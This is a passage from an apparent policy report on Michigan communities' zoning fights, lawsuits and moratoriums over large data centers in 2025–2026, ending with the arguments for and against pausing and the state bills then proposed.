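| Lyon Township | No, according to the developer | Gave conditional approval in September 2025, then adopted a moratorium in March 2026 | The final site plan was due for review in September 2026 |
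| Van Buren Township | Apparently not | Approved the final site plan in October 2026 | Google cleared its last major permitting hurdle |
| Wixom | No, if M-1 zoning already allows data centers, which is disputed | Adopted a moratorium in March 2026 and refused a waiver in July | The developer sued in August 2026 |

#### Saline Township

Saline Township had wide legal discretion but still got the data center its board had voted against. The planning commission opposed rezoning the farmland that Related Digital wanted, and the board rejected the rezoning 4 to 1. Two days later, the company and the landowners sued, alleging exclusionary zoning. Their case relied on the township having no industrial land (Goldman 2026, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*), which let them argue that refusing this rezoning kept data centers out of the whole township.

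The township had a possible defense. Its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, had said that demand for data centers was regional, not specific to the township, Planet Detroit reported. But its lawyers recommended settling. They warned that a long case would be expensive and that the developer might avoid local zoning anyway by working with the University of Michigan, which is less bound by it than a private company is. Kelly Marion, the township clerk, cast the only vote for the rezoning because she didn't think the township could win in court. She told Goldman that the township's insurance would cover only part of the cost of fighting the case, and that homeowners could have owed tens of thousands of dollars if the township lost.

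Within weeks the two sides agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its judgment. The township received about $14 million for farmland preservation, fire departments and local projects, and the settlement limited the campus's noise, water use and expansion. The payment was more than ten times the township's annual budget, but less than 0.1% of the $16 billion Goldman gave as the cost of the campus. Because the township never formally rezoned the land, residents lost the chance to challenge a rezoning in a referendum. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road, tried to join the lawsuit to contest the settlement, but a judge turned her down in February 2026, partly because she had asked too late.

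The consent judgment still restricts the board. In 2026 the trustees capped the property value eligible for Oracle's tax break at $4.8 billion. They removed the cap by a 5–0 vote in July after the township's attorney warned that it violated the judgment, according to Planet Detroit.

#### Howell Township

The Howell Township project also needed a rezoning, of 1,077 acres. The township's planning commission had voted against recommending it after a seven-hour meeting, and the county's planning commission had also voted against it. The township board adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20, 2025, and the applicants withdrew in December, saying they wanted to honor the moratorium.

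The moratorium alone probably doesn't explain the withdrawal. Christopher Patterson, who was also the township's attorney, told Planet Detroit that the board could still have voted on the rezoning. Only the site plan would have needed a waiver. The applicants therefore faced a likely refusal. By withdrawing, they avoided one and kept the option of returning under new rules, which the township's treasurer thought they might do.

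The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025) quotes opponents' complaint that the township's moratorium contained an exception large enough to defeat its purpose. They apparently meant the waiver. Wixom's moratorium had the same potential weakness, but its council refused the only waiver a developer is known to have requested.

#### Lyon Township

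Lyon Township's trustees adopted their moratorium on March 2, 2026, not in May, as Michigan Public reported. Rajkovic (2026), in *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*, reported the vote the next day and gave an end date of September 8. That is 180 days after March 12, so the moratorium probably took effect ten days after the vote.

Either date was too late to stop Project Flex, which the planning commission had conditionally approved in September 2025. The developer, Verrus, has said the project was a planned use for the site and needed no variances, according to WHMI's *Oakland County Election Commission Approves Recall Petition Language For Lyon Township Board*. Lise Blades, a trustee, told the station that many people in the township were upset about the location, but that she couldn't vote on projects that don't come before the board.

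In spring 2026 the trustees unanimously denied an easement (permission to use land) for stormwater work that the project needed, according to Populer's *Lyon Township board denies easement for hyperscale data center Project Flex*. They had approved the other easements for the same business park. An easement isn't a zoning approval, so the rule that a complying site plan must be approved doesn't directly apply. But Verrus could use the board's earlier approvals to argue that the trustees were trying to block a data center they had no power to refuse.

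In May a lawyer for Verrus told the township that the plan met every requirement and that the company would sue if approval took much longer, as WXYZ's *Lyon Township residents push back on data center as developer threatens lawsuit* reported. By August Verrus was offering $10 million in community benefits and promising less noise than the site's industrial zoning allows. Its final site plan was due before the planning commission on September 14, six days after the moratorium was scheduled to end, according to WHMI's *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September*. It is not known whether the commissioners approved it, so their latest known decision is the conditional approval from 2025.

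Residents have tried to recall all seven trustees. *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) found that recall campaigns over data centers had struggled to reach the ballot and that local leaders said they had no power to stop the projects.

#### Van Buren Township

Van Buren Township's planning commission voted 5 to 1 on October 14, 2026, to approve the final site plan for Google's one-gigawatt data center. The project covers 282 acres near Detroit's main airport. The commission used site plan review, which suggests that the zoning already allowed a data center there. Many residents objected, but Smotrich-Barr (2026) pointed out in *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* that local zoning boards have to approve projects that meet the rules.

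The commissioners still had some influence. Several praised Google for working with the township to limit noise, according to House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*. ("Hyperscale" refers to the very large data centers that the biggest technology companies use.)

Google also needed state and county approvals, which the township didn't control. State regulators approved its wetland permits in August and a 20-year electricity contract with DTE on October 1. Kast and Oldani (2026) reported in *Wayne County commissioners override veto to approve Google data center tax incentives* that the commissioners approved tax incentives and a community benefits package over the county executive's veto. Google expects to start drawing power in late 2027.

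### Where Wixom fits

Wixom's position is closer to Lyon's and Van Buren's than to Saline's or Howell's. Griffin's company already has industrial land, so it doesn't need a rezoning that the council could refuse. If data centers count as a permitted use in M-1, the city's main power is to change the rules before it has to decide on a plan.

Lyon's planning commission had already approved a project when the township's trustees acted. Wixom's council acted before anyone had filed an application, which gave the city a much better chance of applying its new rules to the project that worried people. Wixom's draft would also allow data centers in industrial districts, so Griffin's company can't bring the same claim as the Saline lawsuit.

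Springfield Township may be the closest match to Wixom. According to *Michigan Moratoria*, its board adopted a 180-day moratorium in December 2025 after someone expressed interest in an 84-acre site for two or three buildings of about 250,000 square feet each. The township discussed allowing small data centers by right in some districts and making large ones a special land use. Wixom's June draft did not distinguish between data centers by size.

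The dataset also links Griffin's partner, Sansone Group, to a potential 412-acre project in York Township, south of Ann Arbor. York's board adopted a six-month moratorium on February 12, 2026. If the link is correct, Sansone faced moratoriums in two Michigan communities within six weeks.

At least ten of the 34 entries list only a resolution as their legal basis, as is the case with Wixom's moratorium. If Griffin's company won its argument that a city needs an ordinance to pause its zoning, the moratoriums in those communities could be vulnerable to the same challenge.

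### The case for pausing

The main argument for moratoriums, made by lawyers who advise local governments, is that a pause gives a community time to write enforceable rules. Michael Homier told Michigan Public that officials whose zoning doesn't address a new land use owe it to residents to develop regulations. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association said communities had often used moratoriums this way, including for wind turbines in the early 2000s.

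As Patterson described the work, a community starts with its master plan, decides which districts suit which kinds of data center, studies water, electricity and noise, and then writes standards. That is a lot to do in six months. A Lyon Township trustee called the schedule optimistic on the night of the vote, and Wixom's planning commission needed more than six months to produce a draft. But a community without data center rules has to do this work eventually, and it is much less useful after a project has been approved.

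If Saline Township had paused to study data centers before Related Digital applied, it could have zoned a suitable site for them and had a better answer to the claim that it excluded them entirely.

### The case against pausing

**Lost investment and jobs.** The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues in *Michigan legislators consider a variety of proposals, many bad, on data centers* (2026) that people underestimate what data centers contribute to medicine and manufacturing and overlook the revenue they bring. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, has also courted developers, and said the Saline campus should create 2,500 construction jobs and 450 permanent on-site jobs. In Howell Township, deputy supervisor Brent Kilpela thought a data center could multiply tax revenue by six or seven.

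These are supporters' estimates of what finished projects would bring. A moratorium costs a community that much only if the developer leaves for good. If the developer waits six months and then builds, the community loses a few months of revenue and may get better terms.

Officials and lawyers in Saline Township argue from experience about legal costs, because the township was sued for refusing a project. Sarah Mills, who studies land use planning at the University of Michigan, told Goldman that local governments often lack the money to defend their zoning in court. Refusing a project is riskier than pausing one, but the suits against Wixom and Gibraltar show that a moratorium can also lead to legal bills, though neither city is known to have lost.

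Developers argue that it is unfair to landowners if they can't rely on the zoning they bought under. This argument is reasonable where the zoning already allowed data centers, though whether Wixom's did is disputed. It is much weaker for farmland in Saline or Howell, where the owners needed the township to change the zoning before they could build.

### The state bills

Most local officials in a 2026 survey saw data centers as a negative and wanted the state to do more (French, *Survey*, 2026). By June, state senators had proposed two sets of bills.

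The first would impose a one-year statewide moratorium. Jackson (2026) reported in *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* that a few dozen opponents of data centers rallied for a pause in Lansing on June 23. A state law would spare cities and townships from defending their own moratoriums one at a time. It would also avoid the dispute over resolutions, because local governments get their zoning power from the state.

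The second set of bills would allow data centers but regulate them more strictly. *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the bills would cap water use, require developers to cover two decades or more of electricity costs in advance, and make it harder for officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Senate Democrats said the rules could help consumers and the environment (Hermani, 2026, *Michigan Senate Democrats push for stricter data center energy, worker rules*). The payment rule would address residents' fears about utility bills. The limit on non-disclosure agreements responds to complaints like those in Howell Township, where officials had signed such agreements.

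A pause had support in both parties. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Michigan's open U.S. Senate seat, endorsed one in August, according to *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026). Winning the seat would not give him a vote on the state bills.

The Legislature was still considering data center proposals in late August 2026, and neither set of bills is known to have passed by early December. Any that don't pass before the two-year session ends that month will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027.
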